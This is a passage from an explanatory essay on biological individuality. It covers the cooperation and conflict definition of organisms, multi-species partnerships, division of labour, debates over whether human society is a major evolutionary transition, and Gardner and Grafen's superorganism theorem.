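The redwood is a more persuasive counterexample than the honeybee colony. Everyone accepts that a redwood is an organism, even though it has no early germ line and its cells contain the descendants of bacteria, so neither an early germ line nor membership in one species can be necessary. But somebody who thinks that an organism must be one connected body will deny that a honeybee colony is an organism. Queller answered this objection in his 1997 review, in a passage quoted in *David Queller on individuality*. He wrote that if a colony has the cooperation of an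 organism and none of the conflict, consistency requires calling it an organism, and the missing physical connection is "immaterial". He and Strassmann later added that the word matters less than the fact that such cooperative units exist and need an explanation.

Growth from a single cell is the clearest example of a trait that makes organismality much more likely without being essential to it. Fields and Levin (2018), in *Are Planaria Individuals?*, note that people discussing standard multicellular individuals usually assume they begin this way. They propose testing this assumption on freshwater planaria, flatworms that include largely asexual species.

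### Parties, committees and the level above

A liver cell has little conflict inside it, so the 2009 definition seems to count it as an organism. Strassmann and Queller added in *The social organism* (2010) that an organism cannot be part of something larger that is just as unified. The liver cell is part of a body that is just as unified, so the body is the organism. People belong to cities and states, but these are much less unified than a person, so each person is still an organism.

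The worker bee is a harder case. If her colony is as unified as she is, then only the colony is an organism. If it is slightly less unified, which seems plausible because her cells, unlike her nestmates, are nearly clones of one another, then the condition as worded allows both the bee and the colony to be organisms. To apply the condition, a biologist must compare how unified the cells are in a bee with how unified the bees are in a colony.

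In their 2010 paper, Strassmann and Queller also extend Leigh's "parliament of genes" to describe the conflict that remains inside an organism. They add *parties*, which are sets of genes or other parts with the same interests, and *committees*, which work on particular tasks.

The mitochondrial and nuclear genes of flowering plants are an example of two parties. A plant usually passes on its mitochondria through its seeds and not its pollen, so a mitochondrial mutation that stops the plant from making pollen can spread if it leads the plant to make more seeds. Queller and Strassmann (2016), in *Problems of multi-species organisms*, report that many such mutations exist, and that many nuclear genes have evolved to restore male fertility. The nucleus has far more genes than the mitochondria, which probably gives it more chances to produce a useful mutation in these contests. The genes that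 run meiosis could be an example of a committee, since they do one job for all the chromosomes.

### When are two species one organism?

The crustacean *Cymothoa exigua* enters a fish's mouth, destroys the tongue and attaches itself to the stump, where it may do some of the tongue's work. Queller and Strassmann ask us to imagine that other species replace the fish's eyes, its gut and eventually every other part. They call the result Theseus's fish, after the Greek story of a ship whose planks were all replaced over the years. They judge whether it is an organism by whether its parts cooperate. The parts can come from different species, since mitochondria also began as a different species from the cell around them.

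The real crustacean fails this test. It damages the fish's tissues, causes anaemia and slows the fish's growth. It also breeds separately, so it can gain by taking more than is good for the fish.

Some partnerships look harmonious but still don't qualify as organisms. Some ants capture the pupae of other species, which grow up to work in their captors' colony. The colony may run smoothly, but the captives never evolved to help their captors, and selection favours captives that escape or rebel. A bird that feeds a cuckoo chick is in a similar position. Queller and Strassmann exclude these "slaves and dupes" by requiring each party to have evolved to benefit the others.

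Their 2016 paper lists other partnerships, with a verdict on each.

| Partners | Passed on together? | Conflict controlled? | One organism? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex cell and mitochondria | Yes, through females | Yes | Yes |
| Aphid and *Buchnera* | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Braconid wasp and polydnavirus | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Insect and *Wolbachia* | Sometimes | Not well | No |
| Beewolf wasp and *Streptomyces* | Yes | Yes | No |
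| Legume and root bacteria | No | Yes | No |
| Animal and gut microbes | Very rarely | No | No |

*Buchnera* bacteria supply aphids with nutrients missing from their diet. Neither partner can survive without the other, and Queller and Strassmann know of little or no conflict between them. Polydnaviruses have become part of the DNA of certain wasps and help them attack the caterpillars that their young feed on. *Wolbachia* bacteria also live inside their hosts' cells and usually pass to the next generation through the eggs, but they can harm their hosts to spread. In some woodlice and their relatives, *Wolbachia* turns males, which cannot transmit it, into females, which can.

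The last row is the most controversial. Some biologists regard an animal and all its microbes, together called a *holobiont*, as a single organism with a combined genome. Queller and Strassmann object that the mixture of microbes in a gut can change quickly with diet, and that one species can often replace another that makes the same product. Many gut microbes of invertebrates also spend time outside the host, where selection may favour different traits. Young animals mostly get their microbes from sources other than their parents. The microbes benefit their hosts, but many of these benefits may be by-products of how the microbes feed themselves. Queller and Strassmann compare the gut to a forest, whose species affect each other in many ways without forming an organism.

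This argument shows only that gut communities lack the conditions that normally favour cooperation. The definition concerns actual cooperation and conflict, which Queller and Strassmann leave to future research to measure. Given how many species a gut contains, they are probably right to place the burden of proof on those who call the holobiont an organism.

It is more puzzling that the paper lists the beewolf and its *Streptomyces* bacteria as a non-organism. The female carries the bacteria in her antennae and applies them to the chambers where her young develop, and the bacteria then protect the larvae from fungi. The partners are passed on together and their conflict is under control. Perhaps a single service is too little cooperation, but the paper does not explain the classification. The classification of root bacteria and their legumes is similarly puzzling. The slides class them as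 a society, which is the region for high conflict, while the 2016 paper describes the conflict as controlled because the plant can restrict the carbon it gives the bacteria.

### Can anyone measure cooperation and conflict?

In *Contextual organismality*, Díaz-Muñoz, Boddy and colleagues (2016) doubt that it will be easy to find one measure of cooperation and conflict that works for every form of life. They think fitness is the only common basis for comparing all the cases.

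Fitness is a better measure of conflict than of cooperation. Suppose a colony could raise 100 young if its members never competed, but it actually raises 95. Conflict then reduces its output by 5%, and a biologist could in principle calculate the equivalent reduction for a body or a pair of species. To measure cooperation this way, the biologist would also need to know how well the parts would do without one another's help. Neither a liver cell nor a mitochondrion would leave any descendants in the wild, so the comparison can't show which of them belongs to the more cooperative whole.

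A group's position on the chart also depends on which parts the biologist considers. Queller and Strassmann placed whales and mice by looking only at conflict between cells, not conflict between genes, such as meiotic drive and pieces of DNA that copy themselves around the genome. Even conflict between cells may not be negligible in every animal. Marmosets carry cells from their fraternal twins, and Queller and Strassmann say this might cause some conflict within a single body.

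Andy Gardner and Alan Grafen ask whether selection between groups has become so strong relative to selection within them that selection within groups no longer matters, which corresponds to a within-group term of zero in the Price equation. This test is more exact and doesn't require measuring cooperation or conflict, but on its own it would seem to count an ordinary clone of aphids as an organism, since selection has almost no variation to act on among identical members. The chart keeps such a clone out of the organism region because the aphids do so little for each other. The cooperation axis therefore seems worth keeping, even if biologists can only place groups on it roughly.

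### The verdict can change with circumstances

A single point on the chart may also misrepresent a group that behaves differently at different times. When a honeybee colony reproduces, the potential new queens fight to the death, and the colony becomes highly cooperative only after one has won. *Dictyostelium* amoebae hunt bacteria separately while food is plentiful and gather into one body when they starve. A tumour begins when cells stop cooperating with the rest of the body, but cells in an advanced tumour may start to cooperate with each other. For example, a few cells can produce the signals that bring in blood vessels for the entire tumour.

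Díaz-Muñoz and colleagues call this *contextual organismality*, and they want biologists to ask when something is an organism as well as whether it is one. The same circumstance can have opposite effects in different species. Crowding leads the bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* to form a biofilm, a surface-attached community whose cells tend to cooperate more, but it represses biofilm formation in *Vibrio* bacteria.

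Díaz-Muñoz and colleagues also suggest that stability could help identify organisms. The cells of a human body cooperate under a very wide range of conditions. Pregnancy and autoimmune disease can increase conflict within the body, but nobody doubts that the patient is an organism. Groups whose cooperation depends on circumstances may be at an earlier stage of unification. If so, loosely integrated partnerships should vary more with their surroundings than closely related partnerships that have become permanent. They offer this as a prediction for others to test.

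Context matters more for *Dictyostelium* than for honeybees. By this definition, the slime mould is an organism during only part of its life, so it is a weaker counterexample than the table of traits implies. Honeybee queens finish fighting before the new colony's cooperative life begins. Sperm also compete to fertilise an egg, and biologists still consider the animal that develops from it an organism.

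### Organisms that are not units of selection

A bobtail squid and its bacteria may cooperate closely, but the pair does not meet Lewontin's conditions as a unit because it does not leave offspring pairs that inherit its traits. A young squid acquires its bacteria from seawater, so they are generally not descendants of its parents' bacteria. Queller and Strassmann's concept of the organism can still include such a pair because it does not depend on how the parts are inherited, as *Some theoretical insights into the hologenome theory of evolution* points out.

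Queller and Strassmann accept that a Darwinian individual, which has the properties required for selection to act, differs from an organism, which is the adapted result of selection. They prefer the word "organismality" to "individuality" partly because some philosophers count whole species as individuals, and a species is never an organism.

A pair can have adaptations even if selection never acted on the pair, because each partner can evolve separately to help the other. Ants that defend an acacia get a healthier tree, with more hollow thorns to nest in and more of the food it grows for them, and a tree that provides more of both attracts more defenders. Selection acts on the ants and on the tree, and their adaptations fit together. This can produce a good deal of cooperation, but conflicts usually remain, and Queller and Strassmann do not count the ants and the tree as one organism.

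Other writers separate the two ideas for different reasons. The philosopher Subrena Smith, in *Organisms as Persisters*, defines organisms by how they develop and persist in their surroundings, without reference to evolution. She still counts the man-of-war and the honeybee colony as organisms. Pradeu (2016), in *Organisms or biological individuals?*, argues that philosophers have relied too heavily on evolution and should give physiology an equal place. In earlier work he used the immune system to mark an organism's boundary, which can include a person's gut microbes along with the person. For Bourke, individuality is the broader concept and organismality its most extreme form.

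In her 2025 book *The Units of Life*, the philosopher Ellen Clarke holds that the most important kind of biological individual is the *evolutionary individual*, which is anything capable of founding a new evolving lineage. Dupré (2026) explains in *Ellen Clarke's The Units of Life* that, for Clarke, being such an individual depends on two kinds of mechanism. *Policing* mechanisms, which for her include single-cell bottlenecks and germ lines, limit competition among the parts. *Demarcation* mechanisms make individuals distinct from one another, as sex does by giving each offspring a new combination of genes. Both can be imperfect, so being an evolutionary individual is a matter of degree.

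One of Clarke's examples is Pando, a grove of aspens in Utah that covers about 43 hectares and may have grown from a single tree over some 80,000 years. Some biologists would call all of this growth rather than reproduction because, as Godfrey-Smith (2014) describes in *Philosophy of Biology*, they think new stems with the same genes continue the same individual. Clarke thinks Pando was clearly one individual when it was young. Since then, roots have decayed and parts of the grove have diverged genetically, so those parts have gradually begun to qualify as individuals themselves. She thinks there is no exact moment when one became many, and that biologists can choose how much error to tolerate.

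Dupré objects that a concept for counting things is of little use if people can choose how to count. He would treat organisms as processes, like rivers, which can split and merge and have no exact number of tributaries. He also questions Clarke's cautious suggestion that the evolutionary concept should rank above its rivals because scientists can use it for more purposes. He points out that most research in physiology or molecular biology has little immediate use for it.

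The choice between the concepts affects how we classify some partnerships. Clarke's evolutionary individual contains only what is inherited together, so it includes an aphid's *Buchnera* bacteria but leaves out the bacteria that light up a squid. Queller and Strassmann, in their slides, treat both partnerships as organisms.

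## Are division of labour and mutual dependence enough?

A modern city has thousands of occupations, and few of its people could feed, clothe and house themselves without the others. In this respect, people seem to depend on one another about as much as bees in a hive do. Some researchers have therefore proposed that human society is becoming an individual, or that it became one long ago. Whether they are right depends partly on which kind of division of labour a transition requires.

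In a *functional* division of labour, the parts do different jobs, as when some bees forage while others feed the young. In a *reproductive* division of labour, some parts reproduce and the rest help them. A honeybee colony has both. A city has only the functional kind, because surgeons, plumbers and bus drivers do different jobs but people in all three occupations have children.

### When specialising pays

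The volvocine algae are the standard example of how a division of labour can begin. In a colony of *Gonium*, which usually has 8 or 16 cells, every cell swims with its whip-like flagella and later divides to form a new colony. A colony of *Volvox carteri* has about 2,000 small cells that swim and never reproduce, and up to 16 large cells that reproduce and do not swim.

These algae must swim to stay near the light, but a cell cannot keep swimming for long while dividing because it uses some of the same internal structures for both. This matters little in a small colony, where each cell divides only a few times. To produce a large colony, a cell must divide many more times, and if every cell did this at once, the parent colony would sink.

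Richard Michod and his colleagues describe the problem as a trade-off between survival and reproduction. A cell can put all its effort into one or split it between the two. The trade-off is *convex* if a cell that splits its effort equally does each job less than half as well as a specialist, and *concave* if it does each job more than half as well.

Michod's model of specialisation multiplies a group's average survival by its average reproduction. A pair with one specialist in survival and one in reproduction has a fitness of 0.25. The fitness of a pair of generalists depends on the shape of the trade-off between survival and reproduction.

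| Trade-off | Generalist's score at each job | Fitness of two generalists | Fitness of two specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convex | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.25 |
| Straight line | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Concave | 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.25 |

Specialising makes a pair of cells about four times as fit when the trade-off between swimming and reproduction is convex, but about half as fit when it is concave. In Michod's account, the trade-off becomes more convex as colonies grow, because a cell has to give up more swimming before it can produce even one offspring colony. This would explain why the small volvocine species have no specialised cells and the largest do.

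The shape of the trade-off explains why the colony benefits, but not why the swimming cells keep helping. Like an animal's skin cells, they leave no descendants and rely on reproductive cells to pass on the genes they share.

In *Volvox*, the functional and reproductive divisions of labour are the same, because swimming keeps most cells from reproducing. In more complex groups, a reproductive division of labour may need to come before a functional one. McShea (2023), in *Four reasons for scepticism about a human major transition in social individuality*, explains this with a model by Carl Simpson. If a group has no specialised breeders, its offspring groups start from a sample of its members, and a large sample will probably include some defective ones. If 5% of members are defective, a sample of 20 has a 36% chance of containing none, compared with 95% for a single founder. Once a few breeders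 can found new groups by themselves, the other members are free to specialise in other tasks.

Simpson found this pattern in a sample of thousands of social and colonial species. Coral colonies have no specialised breeders and essentially no division of labour. Colonies of bryozoans, which are tiny aquatic animals, have specialised breeders and other members that specialise in feeding or defence.

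### The point of no return

In some colonies, such as those of *Polistes* paper wasps, most females have no permanent caste, and a helper can still mate and breed. *Superorganismality and caste differentiation as points of no return* (Boomsma and Gawne, 2018) argues that a transition happens only when all the helpers have irreversibly committed to their role. Boomsma and Gawne describe three stages, which they think are the same for insect colonies and bodies.

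| Stage | Insects | Cells |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Breeders may or may not have helpers | Single-celled organisms may or may not have helper cells |
| 2 | Breeding requires helpers, but at least some helpers could still become breeders | Only groups with body cells can reproduce, but some body cells could still enter the germ line |
| 3 | All workers stay unmated for life | No body cell can enter the germ line |

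By the second stage, no member can breed outside a group, so on this account even complete dependence is not enough for a transition.

Boomsma and Gawne's third stage includes ants, higher termites, hornets and their close relatives, and the group of bees that honeybees and bumblebees belong to. Some of these lineages have lost a caste, usually after becoming parasites, but none has returned to a state in which every member can mate. Workers that never mate may still be fertile. A honeybee worker can lay male eggs, but she cannot mate and found her own colony.

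The threshold matters because it changes how selection acts on helpers. Selection preserves the abilities a helper would need to breed as long as she might do so one day. Once helpers have no chance of breeding, their genes spread mainly through the colony's success, so they can evolve bodies that would be useless for living alone. Boomsma and Gawne argue that this is when different castes can begin to evolve to complement each other.

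Few lineages have crossed the threshold. Boomsma and Gawne think crossing it requires parents that mate for life, for the relatedness reasons described earlier. Even then, helping would have to keep its small advantage without interruption for a huge number of generations before development changed permanently.

Boomsma and Gawne treat the threshold as yes-or-no and object to Queller and Strassmann's continuous scales of cooperation and conflict. They also don't think colony size is a reliable guide. Some paper wasps without permanent castes live in much larger colonies than bumblebees, which do have permanent castes.

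A yes-or-no threshold is easier to check than a position on a scale, but it fits mergers of different species less well. A mitochondrion never gave up reproduction to help a relative breed. Bourke reports that in Boomsma's later work, the equivalent step is for the host cell to enclose its partner completely and reproduce together with it. This condition differs from becoming a lifelong helper, although both prevent a part from returning to independent life.

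### How specialised and dependent have people become?

Comparisons between societies and organisms go back at least to Plato, and the Victorian philosopher Herbert Spencer based much of his sociology on one. Carmel (2023), in *Human societal development*, tried to make the comparison measurable. He used three criteria that he and Ayelet Shavit had already applied to the evolution of multicellular organisms and insect colonies:

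- **Size:** the number of people in a single society, such as a tribe, city-state or empire.
- **Specialisation:** roughly, the number of different occupations in it.
- **Inseparability:** the inability of a person or small group to leave, survive and reproduce in complete isolation from any other society.

Carmel tracked the largest society at each point over the last 12,000 years. The table gives some of his estimates, including his starting estimate for the older foraging societies.

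| Society | Approximate population | Distinct occupations |
|---|---|---|
| Tribes of foragers | Hundreds | 2–4 |
| First Mesopotamian city-states, from 5,800 years ago | Tens of thousands | More than 10 |
| Ancient Egypt, 5,100 to 3,900 years ago | About 1 million at first, and more later | More than 60 |
| Roman Empire | Tens of millions | Several hundred |
| Modern states | Over 1 billion in China | 5,412 on a United States government list |

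Carmel's measure of size can never fall, because he chose to record only new maximums and ignore collapses. But an increase from hundreds to more than a billion is much too large for this choice to explain. The trend in occupations is also clear, even if the exact numbers depend on how finely each source divides the work.

Carmel has much less evidence for inseparability, and he acknowledges that there are no data on how often groups broke away in the distant past. He reasons that a few foragers could leave their band and start another because each had most of the necessary skills. Small groups of farmers could sometimes do the same, as when Polynesians settled Rapa Nui (Easter Island) in the twelfth or thirteenth century. Once cities had specialised trades and central governments, no small group would have had all the skills it needed. He therefore treats inseparability as nearly complete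 in every city-state, kingdom and nation since then.

*The origins of human cumulative culture* suggests that this dependence began much earlier. It proposes that ancient foragers' knowledge grew until no individual could master a significant fraction of it, which made specialists irreversibly dependent on each other. This seems to conflict with Carmel's claim that foragers had most of the skills needed for a fresh start. Both could be right if one person couldn't leave alone but a few people with different skills could leave together.

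Carmel concludes that human society is undergoing a "socio-cultural transition in individuality", which he presents as a hypothesis for others to test. He thinks the transition is still embryonic because states often collapse soon after they form. He acknowledges that each of his three trends could occur without a transition.

His comparison also shows a major difference between human societies and other cases. In bodies and insect colonies, reproductive specialisation came first, in groups of hundreds, and other kinds of specialisation came much later. Human societies of more than a few thousand people all have functional specialisation, but reproductive specialisation has not appeared even among billions of people.

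Carmel explains this with an idea from the biologist Eva Jablonka. A biological transition works through changes in genes, so some units have to leave more descendants than others, whereas a society can become more complex because its members change their behaviour, without anyone dying or having fewer children. This plausibly explains how cities became complex, but it weakens the comparison with biological transitions because it requires no selection among societies.

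### Four reasons for doubt

McShea gives four reasons to doubt that human society belongs on the same list as the eukaryotic cell and the ant colony. He doesn't claim that a human transition is impossible, and he accepts that people may have formed a new kind of individual by a completely different route from cells and insects.

Human groups have unclear boundaries. Selection can act on a society as a unit only if its members interact more with each other than with outsiders. The cells in a body meet this condition, but a person may belong to a family that spans several villages, a profession that crosses national borders and a local tennis club. McShea compares these overlapping ties to a box of chocolates that melt together until no separate pieces remain. A chain of command doesn't solve the problem, because the sergeants a captain commands are not parts of the captain.

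McShea's second reason is that societies succeed mainly by lasting and growing, rather than by leaving more offspring than their rivals. He thinks most of them probably leave no daughter societies. An aspen can succeed in a similar way, since one that spreads quickly across a hillside may replace its neighbours without producing a seed. Complex adaptations, however, come from reproduction. A thousand offspring can test up to a thousand variations at the same time, while a single growing society has to try its changes largely one after another.

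The third reason is that people can change jobs, although this gets harder with age. A firefighter can become a pianist, whereas a liver cell never becomes a nerve cell, and many insects and bryozoans have bodies built for one task. People are even less specialised in reproduction. Women bear the children but can also do most other work, and men often invest a great deal in raising children. Almost any small, randomly chosen group of people could therefore found a new society. McShea accepts that this flexible division of labour might work better than a permanent one, but argues that it differs from what happened in other transitions.

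McShea calls his fourth reason the *complexity drain*. When a larger individual evolves, its parts tend to become simpler, because the whole does many things they once did for themselves. Mitochondria lost most of their genes, the cells of animals and plants have fewer internal structures than free-living single-celled organisms, and some worker insects have no ovaries. McShea finds no comparable loss in people. Human brains may have shrunk over the last few thousand years, but he considers this inconclusive.

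McShea and Carmel disagree about how much people depend on society. McShea thinks people are still physically capable of surviving alone in the wild, unlike any of their cells. Carmel thinks small groups can no longer separate from society because they lack the knowledge to do so. Both could be right, but lost knowledge, such as how to fish, is easier to recover than a lost organ, such as a worker ant's ovaries. Human dependence is therefore much less permanent than an ant's by Boomsma and Gawne's standard.

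McShea describes much of his evidence as impressionistic and calls for measurements of who interacts with whom and how often societies divide. His reasons differ in strength. The complexity drain and permanent castes are typical results of a transition, so a new kind of individual might lack them. The lack of offspring is a more serious problem because it concerns one of Lewontin's conditions for natural selection.

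### Stalled partway, or on another road?

In *Are we stalled part way through a major evolutionary transition*, Stearns (2007) raised the possibility that humans began a transition and did not finish it. According to Carmel's summary of the argument, cultural evolution at first favoured cooperation within groups, but this effect weakened as groups became larger and more dependent on each other, because people's loyalties became divided. McShea quotes Stearns as suggesting that the transition may have stalled when "group boundaries became fuzzy".

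Carmel and Stearns both describe an incomplete transition, but Carmel sees the growth of large, interdependent societies as evidence of progress towards a new individual. Stearns thinks this growth may have stopped that progress, because a person who belongs to several groups isn't fully part of any of them. Trade between nations, for example, makes people more dependent on one another but makes each nation less distinct as a unit.

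Boomsma and Gawne reject the comparison with ants more firmly. Some biologists have called humans eusocial and pointed to menopause as a kind of reproductive altruism, because older women stop having children and may help their relatives. Boomsma and Gawne reply that menopause happens to women in general and does not divide them into breeders and helpers. They also argue that our ancestors were never monogamous enough for such a transition. People are fairly monogamous compared with other great apes, but not compared with the ancestors of ants and termites, which mated for life.

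### The case from culture

Many supporters of a human transition answer these objections by looking at culture instead of genes. Timothy Waring and Zachary Wood argued in 2021 that people increasingly inherit useful information through culture. A person in the Arctic, for example, stays warm mainly because earlier generations worked out how to make suitable clothes. In *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution* (2025), Nejad Kourki describes Waring and Wood as combining two shifts, one from genetic to cultural inheritance and a resulting one from individual people to societies as "cultural superorganisms".

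The second change relies on *cultural group selection*, in which groups with more useful customs replace or outlast other groups. Peter Richerson and Robert Boyd explain how customs could last long enough for this to happen. People tend to copy the majority of their group, and they punish rule-breakers. This can keep group members similar to each other and different from their neighbours, even when individuals move between groups.

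Supporters also argue that humans have unusually little competition within groups. *Prosocial World's Truth and reconciliation for group selection 17*, a blog post, describes human evolution as "a full-fledged major transition" because our ancestors became the primate equivalent of a single organism or an insect colony. It notes that intense competition within groups limits cooperation in most other primates. This argument is more relevant than counting occupations because it concerns the suppression of internal competition. But human groups could have less internal competition than other primate groups and still have far more than a body or a honeybee colony.

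Dinah Davison and Michod instead treat the traditions themselves as the individuals. They compared the steps of volvocine evolution with early human culture and concluded that human culture had gone through a transition. To hunt large animals, for instance, people needed separate traditions for making tools, finding prey and processing meat, and each was useful mainly in combination with the others. Davison and Michod therefore attribute fitness and division of labour to the group of traditions, not to the people.

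Nejad Kourki objects that a tradition is more like a trait than an individual. A group has a way of hunting much as a bird has a way of building a nest. He accepts that traditions may differ somewhat from biological traits, because groups can borrow and mix them, but he maintains that they are not comparable to individual organisms.

In *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions* (2023), Carmel, Shavit and colleagues introduce a collection of papers on both sides of this debate. They describe the field as largely speculative and its ideas as tentative. The proposals in the collection differ on when the transition happens. One dates it to at least half a million years ago, others to the start of farming, and Rainey's proposal about people and AI places it in the future.

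### Dependence without reproduction

McShea argues that his four reasons don't depend on whether a society passes on its traits through genes or culture, since selection could produce individuals through either. Nejad Kourki agrees that the decisive question is whether societies form a population of reproducing units. He argues that Carmel's inseparability criterion can't settle this question, because people can lose the ability to live apart without their society gaining the ability to reproduce.

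Greek colonies around the Mediterranean show that asking whether people can separate from their society is different from asking whether the society reproduces. Carmel mentions the colonies as evidence that people could not fully separate, because the colonies kept up relations with the cities that founded them. But founding a colony is about as close as a human society comes to having offspring, especially if the colony keeps the founding city's customs. Continued ties are evidence for a transition if the test is inseparability, whereas a test of reproduction depends on whether the colonies are distinct new societies. Such colonies are an exception to the claim that societies don't reproduce, though McShea and Nejad Kourki would say they were too rare to produce complex adaptations.

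Nejad Kourki adds objections from the philosopher Kim Sterelny, who doubts that selection among groups had more than a minor role in human adaptation. Forager communities competed with only a few others, and they lasted so long that selection among them would have been slow, yet people adapted quickly to new conditions. It is also hard to say which groups were competing. People often moved between the small bands they lived in, so the bands probably differed little. Groups that shared a language differed more, but they didn't act as units.

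Inheritance is also a problem, because a child learns from parents, neighbours, friends and direct experience, so a custom may have no single source. Counting population growth and immigration as a kind of group fitness would avoid the problem of slow turnover, but Sterelny considers this growth rather than reproduction, just as a large tree isn't fitter simply because it has more cells.

Nejad Kourki argues that biologists should keep the requirement for reproduction, even if supporters answer that cohesion and cooperation are enough. He says that without reproduction the theory cannot explain adaptation, so relaxing the requirement would leave a vague comparison. He still thinks human history may include major transitions in the wider sense, which covers changes in how people store and pass on information. This seems the most reasonable conclusion from the present evidence, because language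 and writing clearly changed what people could inherit from each other but did not give societies a regular way to produce offspring.

Carmel's strongest reply is that complete dependence makes the society the main unit of selection, because nobody can survive its collapse. But members with a common fate can differ in how many children they leave. Suppose 100 people live on an island and would all die without each other's work. Half belong to families that raise three children per adult, and half to families that raise one. The larger families grow from 50% of the population to 75% in one generation. If the difference is heritable, selection is acting within the society, while the island itself has produced no offspring islands.

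The larger families can outcompete the smaller ones and still get the work that the smaller families did, because their children can learn it. A complex cell can't replace its mitochondria like this, because its other parts can't learn to do what mitochondria do. People depend mostly on jobs getting done, and the people who do them are to some extent replaceable, so this dependence does less to align the fitness interests of particular families.

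A modern city would therefore score high on integration, one of Godfrey-Smith's three parameters, but very low on the other two, the bottleneck and the germ line. The same could be true of a firm whose people and AI agents cannot work without each other.

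## Does an evolutionary individual act as one agent with one goal?

Cities rarely leave offspring, so selection among them has had little chance to shape their inhabitants. Selection can do much more to a whole that reproduces regularly, such as a cactus. Cacti with sharper spines lose less flesh to grazing animals and so leave more offspring, as do cacti whose stems hold more water. Over many generations, selection favors versions of each part that increase the whole plant's reproduction. Biologists can then predict a cactus's traits by treating it as if it had the goal of reproducing and used its spines and stem to achieve it.

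This is the usual argument for treating a Darwinian individual as a unified agent, and it doesn't require the individual to want anything. For example, a biologist might say that honeybee workers eat each other's eggs because they want the queen's offspring to survive instead. In *Goal Attributions in Biology*, Okasha (2022) defends this way of speaking as a metaphor for why the behaviour evolved. Hormonal impulses actually drive the bee, and he thinks her nervous system is too simple for such desires.

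### Unity of purpose

In his 2018 book *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, Okasha had set a condition for using this metaphor. An organism must have *unity of purpose*, meaning that its traits evolved because they all contributed to one goal, its fitness. Biologists can identify the function of a single trait without considering the others, but they can attribute a goal to the whole organism only if the functions of its traits fit together.

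He compares this with how we understand people. A person's goals have to be roughly consistent, and her actions have to further them. If she fails too badly at either, nobody can say what she is trying to do.

Animals can fail in both ways. Some males of the fruit fly *Drosophila pseudoobscura* carry an X chromosome with genes that eliminate all sperm carrying a Y. These males produce far fewer working sperm, all carrying the X. Most of a male's traits help him reproduce, but this one benefits the X chromosome at his expense. An ant infected with a certain liver fluke climbs a blade of grass every evening and clamps itself to the tip. This makes a sheep more likely to eat the ant, which the fluke needs to complete its life cycle. The ant behaves as if it had two incompatible goals.

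Okasha gives a hypothetical example of an action that defeats its own goal. A gene that made a mother mouse kill any pups without a copy of it could spread, even though she would have fewer surviving offspring. Biologists would misunderstand the fly, the ant or this mouse if they treated it as fully unified. Okasha thinks biologists can usually ignore this problem because organisms have evolved effective ways to suppress internal conflict, such as fair meiosis.

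### When is a group like a single agent?

In 2009, Gardner and Grafen, in *Capturing the superorganism*, worked out mathematically when biologists can treat a group as one agent with one goal. They borrowed a method from economics that describes an agent by the strategies available to it and the quantity it tries to maximise. Their agent was a group, its strategy was its observable traits, and the quantity was its expected reproductive success. They then asked whether knowing how close each group came to the maximum would be enough to predict how selection acted on the genes.

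They tested six logical links between the success of groups and changes in genes. In the table, a "new variant" is a genetic variant that is still rare.

| Link | Clones | Full repression of competition | Other groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. If all groups do as well as possible, selection changes no gene's frequency | Yes | Yes | No |
| 2. If all groups do as well as possible, selection favours no new variant | Yes | Yes | No |
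| 3. If all groups fall equally short, selection changes no gene's frequency | Yes | Yes | No |
| 4. If all groups fall equally short, selection would favour at least one new variant | Yes | No | No |
| 5. If groups differ in success, a gene's change equals its covariance with relative group success | Yes | Yes | No |
| 6. If selection changes no gene and would favour no new variant, all groups do as well as possible | Yes | No | No |

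Gardner and Grafen conclude that biologists are fully justified in treating a group as an agent if it is clonal, partly justified if it completely represses internal competition, and not justified otherwise.

The result follows from the Price equation, whose within-group term is zero if group members are genetically identical or all have the same expected fitness. In either case, only differences between groups affect the outcome of selection. Members with the same expected fitness can still end up with different numbers of offspring, so this model of repression allows for sterile workers.

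The cooperators from the earlier example show what happens when neither condition holds. They live in groups of ten, and an individual's fitness is 1 + 2p − 0.5z, where p is the share of cooperators and z is 1 for a cooperator. A group does best when everyone cooperates, which gives each member a fitness of 2.5. Suppose one member is a mutant that doesn't cooperate:

- **The members compete.** The mutant's fitness is 2.8, so it spreads, even though its group's average falls to 2.35.
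- **The members share the cost equally.** The mutant's fitness is 2.35, the same as its groupmates', so selection removes it.
- **The group is a clone.** Every member has the mutation and a fitness of 1, so selection removes it even faster.

Only in the last two cases does selection preserve what a group would do if it were trying to maximise its own success.

Link 4 can fail under repression because an improvement may require several members to have the same new trait. Members of a clone all inherit the trait together, but in a mixed group the mutation may begin in a single member, and nothing ensures that later carriers will end up in the same groups. A group without internal competition can therefore remain below its optimum. Link 6 fails for the same reason.

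Gardner and Grafen also conclude that selection between groups is not enough to produce group adaptations, because selection within groups may still work against them. They argue that policing can't be a group adaptation, since a group counts as an agent only once policing or high relatedness has already removed conflict within it. This suggests that the first steps of a transition must be explained by the parts' own fitness interests.

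### Objections to the result

Gardner and Grafen acknowledge that no real group completely eliminates internal selection. They reply that the theory of individual adaptation also makes idealised assumptions, such as fair inheritance, and still makes successful predictions. They recommend treating groups as agents where internal selection is negligible, and give honeybee colonies as a likely case. This is sensible, but applying a yes-or-no theorem this way still requires a judgement about how much conflict matters.

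Okasha and Paternotte (2012), in *Group Adaptation, Formal Darwinism and Contextual Analysis*, question whether clones are the better case and show that the answer depends on which genes we consider. Suppose a population has groups of four, with members of type A or B, and no competition within groups. Mixed groups (AABB) have twice the fitness of AAAA and BBBB groups, which are equally common. The groups differ in success, but neither A nor B becomes more common, so link 5 fails if we consider only the genes actually present.

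If we consider every gene that could be present, repression satisfies link 5, but clones may fail links 1 and 3. Members of a clone can differ in fitness, perhaps because some receive more help, and a gene found only in the favoured members would spread. Okasha and Paternotte don't choose between the two definitions. They also doubt that link 4 separates clones from other groups, because improving a single animal may also require several mutations at once.

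A more serious problem is that a group can satisfy all six links without doing anything as a group. In 1966, the biologist George Williams distinguished a group adaptation, which evolved because it benefits the group, from a fortuitous group benefit, which is a side effect. For example, one clone of aphids may outgrow another only because each of its members feeds better. Contextual analysis, the method that found no group selection in the herds of fast deer, can normally separate the two, but Okasha and Paternotte point out that it can't do so for a trait that never varies within groups, as in a clone. The six links therefore show that group success predicts how genes will change, but they don't show that the group has any coordinated behaviour.

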